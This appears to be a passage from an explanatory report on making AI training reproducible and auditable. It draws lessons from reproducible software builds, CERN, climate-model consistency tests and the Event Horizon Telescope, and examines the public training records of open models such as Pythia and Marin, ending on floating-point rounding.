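If someone finds illegal images in a public dataset, a company with ingredient lists can search them to find every model that used the dataset. But the lists don't have to say which filters ran before training, or in what order, so the company would need the provenance graph to learn whether the images were removed. Both records depend on the developer to name every ingredient.

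### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds let software engineers test a build record without trusting the person who signed it. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that computers run. If a build is reproducible, anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program separately and compare digests. If an attacker had tampered with the official build server, the digest of its binary would differ from the others. The free operating system Debian and other projects have worked on reproducible builds for years.

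Hatta proposes the same standard for AI. Developers would publish a machine-readable list of every input, including the exact training data, and configure training so that these inputs always produce the same parameters. They would also name the hardware, or supply software that removes differences between chips. Independent organizations would retrain models and publish digests of the results.

Exact retraining has worked on a modest scale. Hatta cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. But he considers full reproduction of a frontier model too expensive to demand of most developers. He would start with small models in particular fields and let checkers rebuild parts of a longer run instead of all of it.

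Two of Hatta's concessions weaken the comparison with software. First, developers could state a tolerance and a statistical test where exact agreement isn't feasible. Digests then can't be used to compare the two models. The checker needs both full sets of parameters, or an agreed way to compare the models' behavior, and someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Second, Hatta would let outside organizations run a finished model rather than retrain it. That costs far less, but it can show only how the model behaves, not which data produced it.

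The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework ranks AI releases by how much their developers disclose. Hatta observes that even its top class, with all 17 components published, doesn't guarantee that a user who rebuilds the model will get identical parameters. An exact rebuild would also reproduce any backdoor in the declared data.

Hatta's most speculative requirements concern AI systems that rewrite their own training code. Each change would go into a signed log that nobody could shorten or edit unnoticed, and every new version would have to remain reproducible. Hatta calls the reproducibility requirement a research target and says no existing design clearly meets it.

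### Proving that one document is on the list

Logs of this kind often use a Merkle tree, a tree of digests. It lets a developer commit to a long list and later prove that one item is on it without revealing the others.

For example, a developer with four documents, A, B, C and D, computes a digest of each. It then joins the digests of A and B and computes a digest of the pair, and does the same for C and D. The digest of these two results is the root. The developer gives the root to a regulator before training begins.

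To prove later that C was on the list, the developer hands over C, the digest of D and the digest of the pair A and B. The regulator computes C's digest, combines it with D's, and combines the result with the digest of the pair A and B. If this gives the original root, C was on the list. The proof needs two digests for four documents, and each doubling of the list adds only one more digest.

A proof for a list of a billion documents takes about 30 digests, because 30 doublings give 2³⁰ places, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 digests take up 960 bytes. The regulator stores only the 32-byte root, while the developer needs about 64 GB to store the whole tree.

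The proof covers only exact copies. If the developer's software removed a single space from a news article before training, the newspaper's own copy would have a different digest and wouldn't match anything in the tree. Proving that a document is absent is also harder. The developer can sort the list by digest and show that two neighboring entries fall on either side of where the missing one would be, but the regulator then needs assurance that the whole list is in order. As with any digest, the developer could still have trained on other data.

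### How many checkpoints to keep

Digests and logs take up little space, but checkpoints are enormous. During training, a common arrangement uses 14 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full checkpoint takes

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

and a thousand of them take 980 TB, nearly a petabyte. Keeping only the working copy would cut this to 140 TB. Those smaller files are enough for testing the model at each stage, but nobody could resume training from them exactly.

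At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model would take 5.25 TB. The team saved one every 250 steps, for a total of 1,800 checkpoints, which would take about 9.5 PB before counting the discarded branches. Keeping only one every 5,000 steps would leave 90 checkpoints, or about 470 TB.

A team can delete a checkpoint and still keep its 32-byte digest. The digest will identify another copy if one is found, but a verifier who wants to re-run part of the training has to start from a checkpoint that still exists. If the remaining checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, checking a single suspicious step could mean repeating up to 1.1% of the pre-training run.

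## How do large scientific collaborations keep shared results reproducible?

Hundreds or thousands of scientists can contribute to a single result in particle physics, climate modeling or radio astronomy, and most of them never read most of the code behind it. Each field handles this differently. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, keep old software working so that someone can rerun it. Climate modelers use a statistical test to check whether a change to their code has altered the results. The astronomers who made the first image of a black hole had separate teams analyze the same data without communicating.

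### Frozen releases at CERN

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), protons collide inside four main detectors, each run by an international collaboration: ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb. Software may have to evaluate up to 100 million detector channels to trace the particles from a single collision. *The Need for a Versioned Data Analysis Software Environment* (Blomer, Berzano and colleagues, 2014) reports that the software behind the discovery of the Higgs boson ran to several million lines. Two physicists using different versions of it could find different particles in the same collisions, so the collaborations issue frozen releases, which are numbered versions that never change after publication.

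*Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) describes how ATLAS makes a stable software release. A build system compiles the current code into a nightly release, and a testing system runs it on the Grid, the worldwide network of computers that LHC physicists share. When a nightly release meets the development goals, the people on release duty turn it into a stable release. Its number has the form A.B.C or A.B.C.D, where A changes at most once a year. ATLAS keeps stable releases indefinitely, so a physicist can give the number in a paper and a colleague can load the same code years later.

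Blomer and colleagues counted 19 ATLAS releases in 2013, each with about 3,900 shared libraries and plug-ins. CMS made 40 releases and ALICE 49. LHCb isn't in the count because it releases about 40 sub-projects separately. Its software librarians had not written down everything they knew about which versions work together.

Larger changes also need *physics validation*. The collaboration processes a large data sample with the new version and compares the results with simulations and with results from previously validated versions. This involves tens of people and takes weeks or months, because they need to understand both the physics and the software.

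The same software release can still give different results if the calibration changes. Detector parts age and drift, so the collaborations keep correction values in a database, along with the period each value applies to. A label, often called a global tag, identifies one consistent set of these values. To repeat an analysis, a physicist needs both the release number and the tag.

### A file system that keeps old software usable

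An engineer installs each software release once on a central server, and the CernVM file system (CernVM-FS) makes it available at hundreds of institutes. Installing thousands of libraries separately at each one would be slow and would introduce mistakes. A physicist's computer shows the whole collection of software but downloads only the files that a program opens. The time from building a release to rolling it out fell from several days to under an hour.

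CernVM-FS stores files by their digests, so it keeps only one copy of a library that is the same in ten releases. A tree of digests fixes the contents of each snapshot, and users can load any earlier snapshot to get the software as it was then. Snapshots can also include the compilers and operating-system programs.

Blomer and colleagues, who developed the system, also describe its limits. It couldn't show what had changed between two snapshots, or why, which matters to anyone comparing a new simulation with an old analysis. It preserves only the environment of a single computer, while many analyses depend on outside databases, storage and login servers that may later shut down.

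Some collaborations do not keep all their old software. *Data preservation at the Fermilab Tevatron* (2017) describes how CDF, an experiment at an American collider that closed in 2011, built new "legacy" software releases without obsolete packages. After validating them, the team removed older releases that still depended on outdated libraries. Physicists can therefore keep analyzing CDF data on newer systems, but anyone repeating an old result may have to use different software from the original analysis.

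### Reviewing an analysis and running it again

Releases cover the shared software. Each analysis also has its own code, which Blomer and colleagues put at around 100,000 lines, with about one user per developer, so few other people are likely to come across its bugs.

Internal review catches some errors. The analysts write a detailed note for colleagues, a committee from outside the team questions it, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft paper. The reviewers mostly read documents and ask for extra checks, so they can miss an error that is visible only in the code or the inputs. One physicist interviewed for *Designing for Reproducibility* (Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues, 2019) gave the example of leaving one simulated dataset off a list. The prediction then lacks a known process, so the real data exceed the prediction and the analyst seems to have discovered new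 physics. "And it's a one-line mistake," he said. To guard against this, he compares his list by hand with the tables in other teams' notes.

REANA, a platform developed at CERN, can re-run a complete analysis on remote computers. A physicist gives it the input data, the code, the containers and a workflow that lists the steps in order. Running the workflow without its author's help is a good test of the records, because a missing file or an undocumented manual step will usually make the run fail.

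RECAST reuses stored analyses to test new theories. Suppose ATLAS searched for one hypothetical particle in 2018 and found nothing, and a theorist later proposes another that would leave similar traces. The collaboration can simulate the new particle, pass the simulated collisions through the original selection, and compare the expected number of events with the number ATLAS saw. This may rule out the new particle without another search.

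### The analyses that CERN's collaborations lost

*Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (Butterworth, Kraml and colleagues, 2025) reports that ATLAS and CMS can no longer reproduce several searches for new physics from the LHC's first run, which ended in 2013, and even some from its second, which ended in 2018. It cites workshop presentations by the two collaborations but gives no count, so readers can't tell how common these losses are. The paper also argues for preservation funding, which may bias its account, but several of its authors belong to ATLAS or CMS and are well placed to know.

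Much of the lost information belongs to individual analyses, so frozen releases couldn't prevent these losses. The main analysts are typically doctoral students or postdocs who move on after publication. Butterworth and colleagues say it is then often impossible to reproduce the work accurately or recover missing information, even inside the collaboration. Many searches are already missing key ingredients, so the collaborations can't include those searches in their internal programs for reusing old analyses.

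Feger and colleagues interviewed 12 physicists (eight from CMS, three from LHCb and one from ATLAS) to learn why physicists don't preserve more of their work. Several said that documenting an analysis takes a lot of time and brings no immediate reward. One, who led a working group, found it more motivating to start a new analysis than to spend time "encoding things". The same physicist expected only about 5% of researchers to preserve their work if they had to do it after finishing.

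Staff turnover makes this worse. As the data grow, analyses take longer, but contracts stay the same length. One interviewee said that if a key person leaves, finishing an analysis can take years. Another expected "orphan analyses", which nobody is responsible for anymore, to become more common. Much of the missing knowledge passes by word of mouth. To find out how something worked in 2009, one physicist had to know the right person, then that person's friend, then the friend's friend.

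The collaborations can't simply order people to keep better records, because universities employ many of the physicists. Another group leader thought that people would fill in compulsory forms carelessly. He wanted a system that helped with the analysis itself, for instance by running it. Before a version of a dataset was deleted, he had to email colleagues to ask whether anyone still needed it, and with 30 or 40 analyses under way he could easily make a mistake. A preservation system could give him a list of who still needed it in minutes.

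The physicists were interviewed as part of work on a CERN preservation service and saw a demonstration of it, which may have made them more favorable to this kind of solution. Twelve people are also too few to show how common each attitude is. But their account of analysts leaving and work going undocumented fits the losses that Butterworth and colleagues describe.

Citations might give researchers a small incentive to make their analyses reusable. Butterworth and colleagues found that ATLAS and CMS papers from 2016 to 2022 received 22% more citations if other researchers could reuse their analysis logic in a public tool. However, this may be because researchers prefer to put important papers into these tools, and one of Feger's interviewees called extra citations only "a mild incentive".

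### A statistical test for climate models

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Running the same version with the same settings on the same machine and number of processors should produce identical output. Moving to another machine or compiler can change how some numbers are rounded, and because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic, these tiny differences soon produce different weather. The climate, meaning the long-term statistics of the weather, should stay the same. Comparing digests of the two outputs can't show whether something went wrong, because the digests would differ either way.

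The developers used to simulate several hundred years on a new machine, typically 400, compare the results with those from a trusted machine, and ask a senior climate scientist to approve them. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a cheaper and more objective procedure:

1. On a trusted machine, the developers run the accepted version 151 times, for one simulated year each. The runs differ only in a random change to the starting air temperature, on the order of 10⁻¹⁴.
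2. For each run, they average 120 atmospheric variables over the year and the whole globe. They then rescale each variable so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the runs.
3. Many of these variables rise and fall together, so the developers convert them into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components. They use the first 50 and record how much each one varies across the 151 runs.
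4. Someone who has changed the code or the machine does three one-year runs and converts the results in the same way.
5. A component fails in one of these runs if it is more than two standard deviations from the accepted mean.
6. The change fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The components can show odd combinations that don't appear in the separate variables. For example, heavy rain and clear skies might each be within the normal range, but together they would be strange.

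The last rule keeps false alarms rare. If a component follows a normal distribution, it has a 4.55% chance of failing in any one run when nothing is wrong. Writing *r* for that chance, the probability of failing in at least two of three runs is

3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³ ≈ 0.6%

With 50 independent components, the chance that three or more do so is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues chose the settings by simulation and got a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

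They then tested changes whose effects they thought they knew. All five harmless changes, such as switching compilers, passed. Of 11 changes to physical settings that should have altered the climate, ten failed, each with 9 to 45 components outside the limits. The eleventh changed how the model smooths out small-scale motion. It passed because it mostly affects extremes, such as very heavy rain, and barely changes global annual averages.

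On other supercomputers, six of nine standard configurations passed and three failed narrowly. When the team repeated the test on two of the machines that had failed, some attempts passed and others didn't. A narrow failure is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may not mean that anything is broken.

The approach has found bugs. An early version exposed an error in the code that simulates clouds, which appeared only on computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Later, a new version of the sea-ice code, which wasn't supposed to change the simulated climate, failed the test on every machine. The developers found several errors in it and had to adjust some settings.

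### Shorter runs and other models

*Nine time steps* describes a version of the test that needs only nine steps, or 4.5 simulated hours, instead of a year-long simulation. *HECT* (2020) proposes a variant that also shows where and when the runs differ.

In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) worked out how to set up the short test for other models. They used it on MPAS-A, a separate atmospheric model, and on a newer version of CESM with far more output variables.

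| | CESM (2015) | MPAS-A (2025) | CESM 2.3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted runs | 151 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Length of each run | 1 year | 12 time steps | 7 time steps |
| Components | 50 | 26 | 130 |
| Limit, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |

The limit is wider for CESM 2.3 because more components mean more chances of a false alarm. With 130 components and a limit of two standard deviations, the formula above would give a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. The runs in the large ensemble are short and the developers rarely have to repeat them, which limits the work. Anyone testing a change still needs only three runs.

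In one test, MPAS-A failed in 88% of the possible sets of three runs after a move to a new computer. The cause was an operation on the new chips that multiplies and adds with one rounding step instead of two. Switching it off cut the failure rate to 0.1%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues still don't know exactly how the operation has this effect. They also stress that the test can't show which of two versions is correct, so a correct repair could fail if the accepted version contains a bug.

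### Separate teams, same data

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio telescopes that work as one. In April 2017, stations at five sites observed M87, a galaxy with a huge black hole at its center. Each pair of telescopes collects only part of the data needed for an image. With so few pairs, many images fit the measurements, and the astronomers have to decide which kinds of image are more plausible.

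*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes two families of methods. The older one, CLEAN, builds up an image from bright points. The other looks for the image *I* with the lowest value of

*J*(*I*) = Σ *α*χ²(*I*) − Σ *βS*(*I*)

The χ² terms measure how badly the image fits the data, and the *S* terms reward properties such as smoothness. The astronomers choose the weights *α* and *β*, as well as the size of the field they reconstruct, and these choices can change the image.

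The collaboration therefore formed four teams, each of which made images without knowing what the others were doing. Some used CLEAN and others used the second approach. When they compared their images, the main feature was a ring about 40 microarcseconds across. The finest spacing the telescopes could measure was about 25 microarcseconds, more than half the ring's width, so the teams had good reason to worry that their methods might shape the result.

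*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) identifies protection against confirmation bias as a key reason for separating the teams. If one team had expected a ring and adjusted its settings until one appeared, re-running its scripts would produce the same ring every time without exposing the mistake. Another team making its own choices would be less likely to make the same mistake.

The teams weren't fully independent, though. Trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the calibrated measurements before anyone made an image. This is good evidence for the ring, but it also means all four teams could have expected one. They used the same observations too, so a calibration error could have misled all of them. The EHT paper singles out the Large Millimeter Telescope in Mexico, whose focus and pointing were unreliable in the early evening. The collaboration also tested its imaging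 methods on synthetic data, where the true image is known.

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration used five teams to image the black hole at the center of the Milky Way. According to *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023), the teams already knew about problems in the data from earlier work and weren't comfortable submitting a single image, so the organizers allowed each team to submit three images or movies. This let the teams show their uncertainty, though it may also have made it easier to find images that agreed.

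### Using these methods for AI training

An AI company could adopt frozen releases with little difficulty, and as an employer it has more power than ATLAS to make people document their work. CERN's losses suggest that it should take particular care to preserve each researcher's own scripts and intermediate files before the researcher leaves. It could also have someone else re-run a sample of small experiments every few months to find missing files while the original author can still supply them.

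The climate test could help when a team changes chips or updates a library. Nobody could afford 151 full training runs of a frontier model, but a team could train a small model that many times for a few hundred steps, with different random seeds. It could then check whether three runs on the new system stay within the normal range for the loss and other measurements. This test would miss faults that appear only in large models or late in training, like K2-Horizon's trouble around step 200,000. Averages could also hide problems, since a bug that damages performance in one rare language might barely affect the overall loss.

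Using separate teams would be most affordable for evaluation, because having two groups independently train a frontier model would roughly double the cost of training. Two groups could receive the same model and the same question, such as whether it can find security flaws in unfamiliar software, and each could design its own test. If they reached the same answer, that answer would be less likely to depend on one group's prompts or scoring.

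Commercial secrecy limits how far these practices could convince outsiders. If a company keeps its data and code secret, outsiders have to take its word for what its internal reviewers found, however good the reviews are. The LHC experiments keep some work private, and analyses in CERN's preservation prototype aren't shared between collaborations. But the experiments have committed to releasing research-quality data, with about 5 petabytes public so far, and the major ones publish their simulation and reconstruction software. Some open AI projects come close to this level of openness, such as Marin, which reviews its experiments in public.

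AI developers also have less time to validate software. Physicists can spend months validating new software because their collisions are already recorded, but an idle cluster of thousands of chips costs money every hour. The K2-Horizon team couldn't have spent weeks validating each of its many restarts. It is more realistic to validate the software before a long run begins and then record every change made during the run.

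It is also unclear who would define the accepted results for AI training. The CESM developers create the reference ensemble, include a summary of it with the software, and delay a new version if it fails the comparison. No organization has a comparable role in AI training. A developer's code runs on libraries, drivers and chips from several other organizations, which update them on their own schedules, and competing laboratories have their own versions of much of the rest. An outside verifier would probably have to use the developer's reference runs, and any bug already in those runs would count as normal.

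## What have openly developed models shown?

Some AI developers publish a model's training records along with its weights. How much an outsider can rebuild from these records depends on what the team wrote down and when.

Meta's engineers kept a logbook while training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, and published it in 2022. It covers crashes, failed machines and changes to the learning rate, and Meta counted at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta didn't release the combined training data, so readers couldn't repeat the run. In the same year BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 mostly volunteer researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. It published a training diary, its code and part of its data. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia, a set of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters.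 Each has 154 public checkpoints, and models trained on the same version of the dataset received the data in the same order. Later projects combined a training diary, like those for OPT and BLOOM, with checkpoints and a recoverable data order, like Pythia's.

### Following one experiment at Marin

Marin publishes its work in progress. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for a nonprofit, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin says it captures all its experiments as GitHub issues, and its records include the failed ones.

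A researcher starts an experiment by stating the question in an issue, then writes the experiment as code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. Once the experiment is running, its measurements appear on Weights & Biases, a website for training logs.

Issue #935, for example, asked whether future models should use a technique called z-loss by default. A language model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *x*ᵢ. The program exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, *Z*, to get probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to stop the scores from drifting. Z-loss adds a penalty to the loss:

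*α*(log *Z*)², where *Z* = Σ exp(*x*ᵢ)

With *α* = 0.0001, a log *Z* of 10 adds 0.01 to the loss. The team compared 1.4-billion-parameter models with and without z-loss and published the results in Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B*. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists the team's conclusion that z-loss seemed harmless, so they would use it.

A better reason to use z-loss came from Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, which the team had begun training without it to keep things simple. In a side experiment, the team lowered the learning rate further than before, hoping to make the model easier to fine-tune, and the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer's state didn't help. The team then repeated the run while tracking the size of the model's parts, and found that the output layer, which produces the scores, was growing out of control. Marin shows the original run, the repeat with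 extra measurements and the run with z-loss on the same charts, so readers can see that z-loss fixed the problem. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that more than a year later, while preparing a model with 535 billion parameters, the team tried leaving z-loss out again but kept it because the training loss rose sharply in long runs.

In Marin, the code for an experiment defines a graph of steps, such as downloading text, converting it to tokens and training on them. Each step saves its output in a folder, and Marin puts a hash of the step's settings and dependencies in the folder's name. If an engineer changes how the text is filtered, the filtered text gets a new name, and so do the tokens and the model made from it. The training step gets its dependencies from the list of datasets, so Marin can't train on one dataset while recording another as the dependency.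 However, the hash includes only the settings that an engineer has marked as versioned, so changing any other setting doesn't change the name.

People missed some mistakes even though the code was public and reviewed. The 8-billion-parameter model had trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens before Hall noticed that it was using position settings from Llama 2, an older Meta model, instead of those from Llama 3. He also got the direction of a running average wrong, which made some early evaluations uninformative. Marin's account of the run describes both errors, but anyone could have found the first one in the code months earlier.

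### What went wrong in the 32B run

Marin's next large model had 32 billion parameters and began training in June 2025. On most days one person kept it running, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The retrospective that Marin published gives the step at which the team made each major change:

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Batches of 7,680 passages instead of 8,192 | Only three of the four groups of chips were still available |
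| 21,010 | Move to older chips, with batches of 8,192 again | The newer chips were no longer reliably available |
| About 56,400 | Lower limit on the size of gradients | Loss spikes |
| 72,233 | New limit on the size of parameter updates | More loss spikes |
| 80,000 | New attention design, with a fresh warm-up of the learning rate | Spikes that the limits couldn't prevent |
| 160,000 | Final phase, with a falling learning rate and better data | Planned |
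| About 174,000 | Extra Python code in the data | Not stated |

The loss spikes were visible to everyone, and Liang posted a chart of them. Some outsiders said the model was doomed, while others thought the spikes were harmless as long as the loss recovered quickly. After a later spike, the loss didn't return to its old level, as Marin wrote in a public log begun that June.

The team tried several repairs from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer also failed in the end. The spikes stopped after the team finally added QK-Norm, which rescales the internal vectors a model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. The failed repairs started from the same checkpoint, so they work as rough controls and make it more likely that QK-Norm was responsible. Recording them also helps other developers avoid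 spending time on the same repairs.

The Marin team had accidentally turned off its new limit on updates for part of the time between steps 74,000 and 80,000, just before the worst instability, and says this may have contributed. A polished paper could easily have left this out, and readers would then have judged the limit by a partly invalid test.

Another problem emerged in the final phase, when the model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This was about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, but the score looked much more reasonable when the team worded the prompts differently. The team traced the problem to a bundle of math data, in which a file called test.json contained the GSM8K test questions. Training on this file had lowered the score because its format differed from the standard prompt, and the model had learned to give the standard format a very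 low probability.

The team had already changed its code to drop test.json, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old data. Marin's naming scheme may explain this. The hash in each folder's name covers settings and dependencies, so changing only the code can leave the name the same. Marin's software then skips the step if the folder already holds a finished result.

The team also suspected its method of shuffling. To decide which passage to read at position *x* in a dataset with *N* passages, the program calculated

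*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*

where *a* and *N* have no common factor. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. Every passage appears once, and nobody has to store the order. But if *a* is very small compared with *N*, neighboring positions read neighboring passages, which may come from the same website. Near step 190,000 the training loss suddenly shifted while the loss on separate test text stayed level, which suggested that the data had changed character rather than the model.

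The team threw away this final phase, returned to step 160,000, and ran it again with a better shuffle and different math and Python data. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. Because the team made all three changes in one rerun, readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

### How well the 32B records hold up

Each phase has its own GitHub issue and experiment file, and Marin repeats the list in the model's public description. A reader can use the details to check some of Marin's numbers. The retrospective puts the first 80,000 steps at 2.679 trillion tokens. With passages of 4,096 tokens and the batch sizes in the table, the total is

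4,096 × (18,500 × 8,192 + 2,510 × 7,680 + 58,990 × 8,192) ≈ 2.679 trillion

The figure for the whole model, 6.437 trillion tokens, excludes the discarded final phase, which used another 1.074 trillion. Readers can work out the full total of about 7.5 trillion only because Marin documented the failed attempt.

The records contain small inconsistencies. The retrospective gives the issue number for the second final phase as #1581 in some places and #1681 in another. According to the log written during the run, the model caught up about 6.5 billion tokens after the switch to QK-Norm, but the retrospective puts it at about 10 billion. Neither discrepancy matters much here, and the loss curves are public, but a summary written afterward can differ from the notes made at the time.

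### Marin's 535B run

Marin's largest model is a mixture-of-experts design that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Pre-training used 18 trillion tokens and finished on November 5, 2026. Open Athena had expected it to finish on December 1. The team documented the architecture, data and predicted loss on GitHub, and anyone could watch the run on a live dashboard.

Before the result was known, the team published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring how well a model predicts language. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Publishing a forecast in advance stops a team from choosing its target after seeing the result. Dial reports that two earlier Marin models of this type finished within 1% of their predicted loss.

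The forecast for the 535B model is a weaker test, because the team planned to keep improving the run and called the forecast a lower bound on performance. If the model beat the forecast, the improvements might be the reason, so a worse result than forecast would be more informative. Dial's chart of the loss marks five changes during the run, including two to the data and two that let the model read longer texts, so readers can at least see where the run departed from its starting recipe.

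The preparations also uncovered a bug in a calculation spread across several chips. In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, it made the measured size of the output layer collapse. Dial found problems like this by running the hardware as much as possible before launch and looking through many charts by hand. A separate issue documents the bug and its fix.

Marin records individual contributions in more detail than most large projects do. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, names the people responsible for the training recipe, the data and other parts of the run, because long author lists make it hard to tell who did what. An outsider with a question about the data mixture therefore knows whom to ask. Hall missed the preparations for the launch because of vacation and illness, and he says this barely disrupted the project. A year earlier, the project had only one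 full-time employee, so this is some evidence that the necessary knowledge is no longer limited to one person.

A project that is open to outsiders may still attract few of them. Marin had invited contributions since at least 2025, but according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), researchers from outside Stanford and Open Athena did not contribute substantially until Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model released in October 2026. For example, Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, produced versions of Snowball that worked better in a computer terminal, and Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software.

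Snowball's post-training branched so often that the team needed good records. They tracked more than 100 variants, with their data, code and design decisions. The released model's ancestry is a graph of 14 models and 15 connections, similar to the provenance graphs that other tools produce. Most of the variants got worse on at least some tests, so a reader who saw only the final model would have little idea how many choices the team made.

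### Other fully open families

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data and checkpoints from each stage of its development. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. They removed web pages from the training data if the owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages had been collected before the opt-out. The table compares the largest Olmo 3 and Apertus models with Marin's 32B model.

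| | Marin 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact shares of named datasets, including new ones from Marin | The full training data | Scripts for preparing the data |
| Data order | Recomputable from the code and data | Recomputable from the code and data | Requires an exact copy of the prepared data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Yes, from every stage | Yes |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
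| Logs | Public during the run | Public | Not in the technical report's summary of what the team released |

Scripts are less useful than the data itself. If a source dataset changes or disappears, the Apertus scripts will produce a different corpus, and therefore different batches. However, a team can publish scripts even when it has no right to redistribute the text.

Marin has tried to rebuild another group's model, an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Hall trained the new version with the original's data and tokenizer, and the attempt was possible because these were fully available. He notes in *Olmo 7B Replication* that he kept the architecture almost the same but used a different method of normalization, the step that keeps numbers inside the model at a similar scale. The copy was therefore close but not exact, and any difference between the two loss curves could come from the normalization,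 the software or the chips.

### What even these records lack

Training data can disappear. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which included Books3, a large collection of pirated books. The Pile's main public host removed Books3 in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, and a legal copy of the original dataset is now hard to obtain. Marin made one of its datasets from Wikipedia files that Wikipedia's operator no longer supports. Marin's version is public, but checking the conversion requires the original files.

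Developers also delete most checkpoints. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team permanently kept one checkpoint per 20,000 steps and deleted the others as it saved new ones. When batches held about 12.6 million tokens, permanent checkpoints were about 250 billion tokens apart.

The reasons for decisions are harder to preserve than the decisions. Marin reports exactly how many times it repeated each high-quality dataset in the final phase, but says it chose these numbers more or less arbitrarily. It wrote the 8B retrospective after the run and warns of possible minor inaccuracies. Some information about Snowball is on Discord, a chat service, where an outsider may have to read long conversations to learn why the team preferred one version to another.

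The hardware is also out of reach for most people. The 32B run started on spare Google chips that could be withdrawn at any time, and their availability determined the batch size. A verifier could not recreate the loss of chips at step 18,500 but could imitate the change in batch size. Kilaru and Hall (2025) say in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* that the 8B run stayed reproducible bit for bit when it stopped and restarted. This claim comes from the software's developers, and no outside retraining supports it.

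An outsider can answer many questions, though, without repeating the whole run. A researcher can check whether test questions were in the training data with access to the data but not the chips. The checkpoints may be enough to check when a model learned to do arithmetic.

Pythia's developers used the order of its training data to test whether models are more likely to recite passages they read near the end of training, since they have had less time to forget them. They found that memorized passages were spread across training roughly as chance would predict. Putting sensitive text early in the run would therefore do little to protect it, at least in models like these. The test required a record of the data order because the weights alone don't show when a model read each passage.

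## Why can the same code and data give a different model?

Two training runs with the same code, data, settings and random seeds can end with different parameters. Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which a chip adds the terms. Engineers can control that order, but this usually slows training. The slowdown ranges from a few percent, for repeating a run on an identical setup, to several times the normal running time.

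### Rounding and the order of addition

Most training uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. It can store 256, which is 100000000 in binary, because the ninth digit is zero. The next number it can store is 258, because 257 is 100000001 in binary and needs all nine digits.

Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1, and rounds after each addition. The number 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last stored digit is zero, which here is 256. The two possible orders therefore give different answers:

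(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Both calculations follow the rules correctly. Floating-point addition just isn't associative, which means that the grouping of the terms can change the total.

Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. This makes the errors much smaller, but the same thing happens at 16,777,216 (2²⁴), where adding 1 twice leaves the total unchanged but adding 2 increases it. A language model computes sums of thousands of terms in every layer for every token, so rounding can differ in many places.

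*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. If one chip always adds from left to right and another always adds in pairs, each is deterministic, but their answers may differ.

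### Where the order changes

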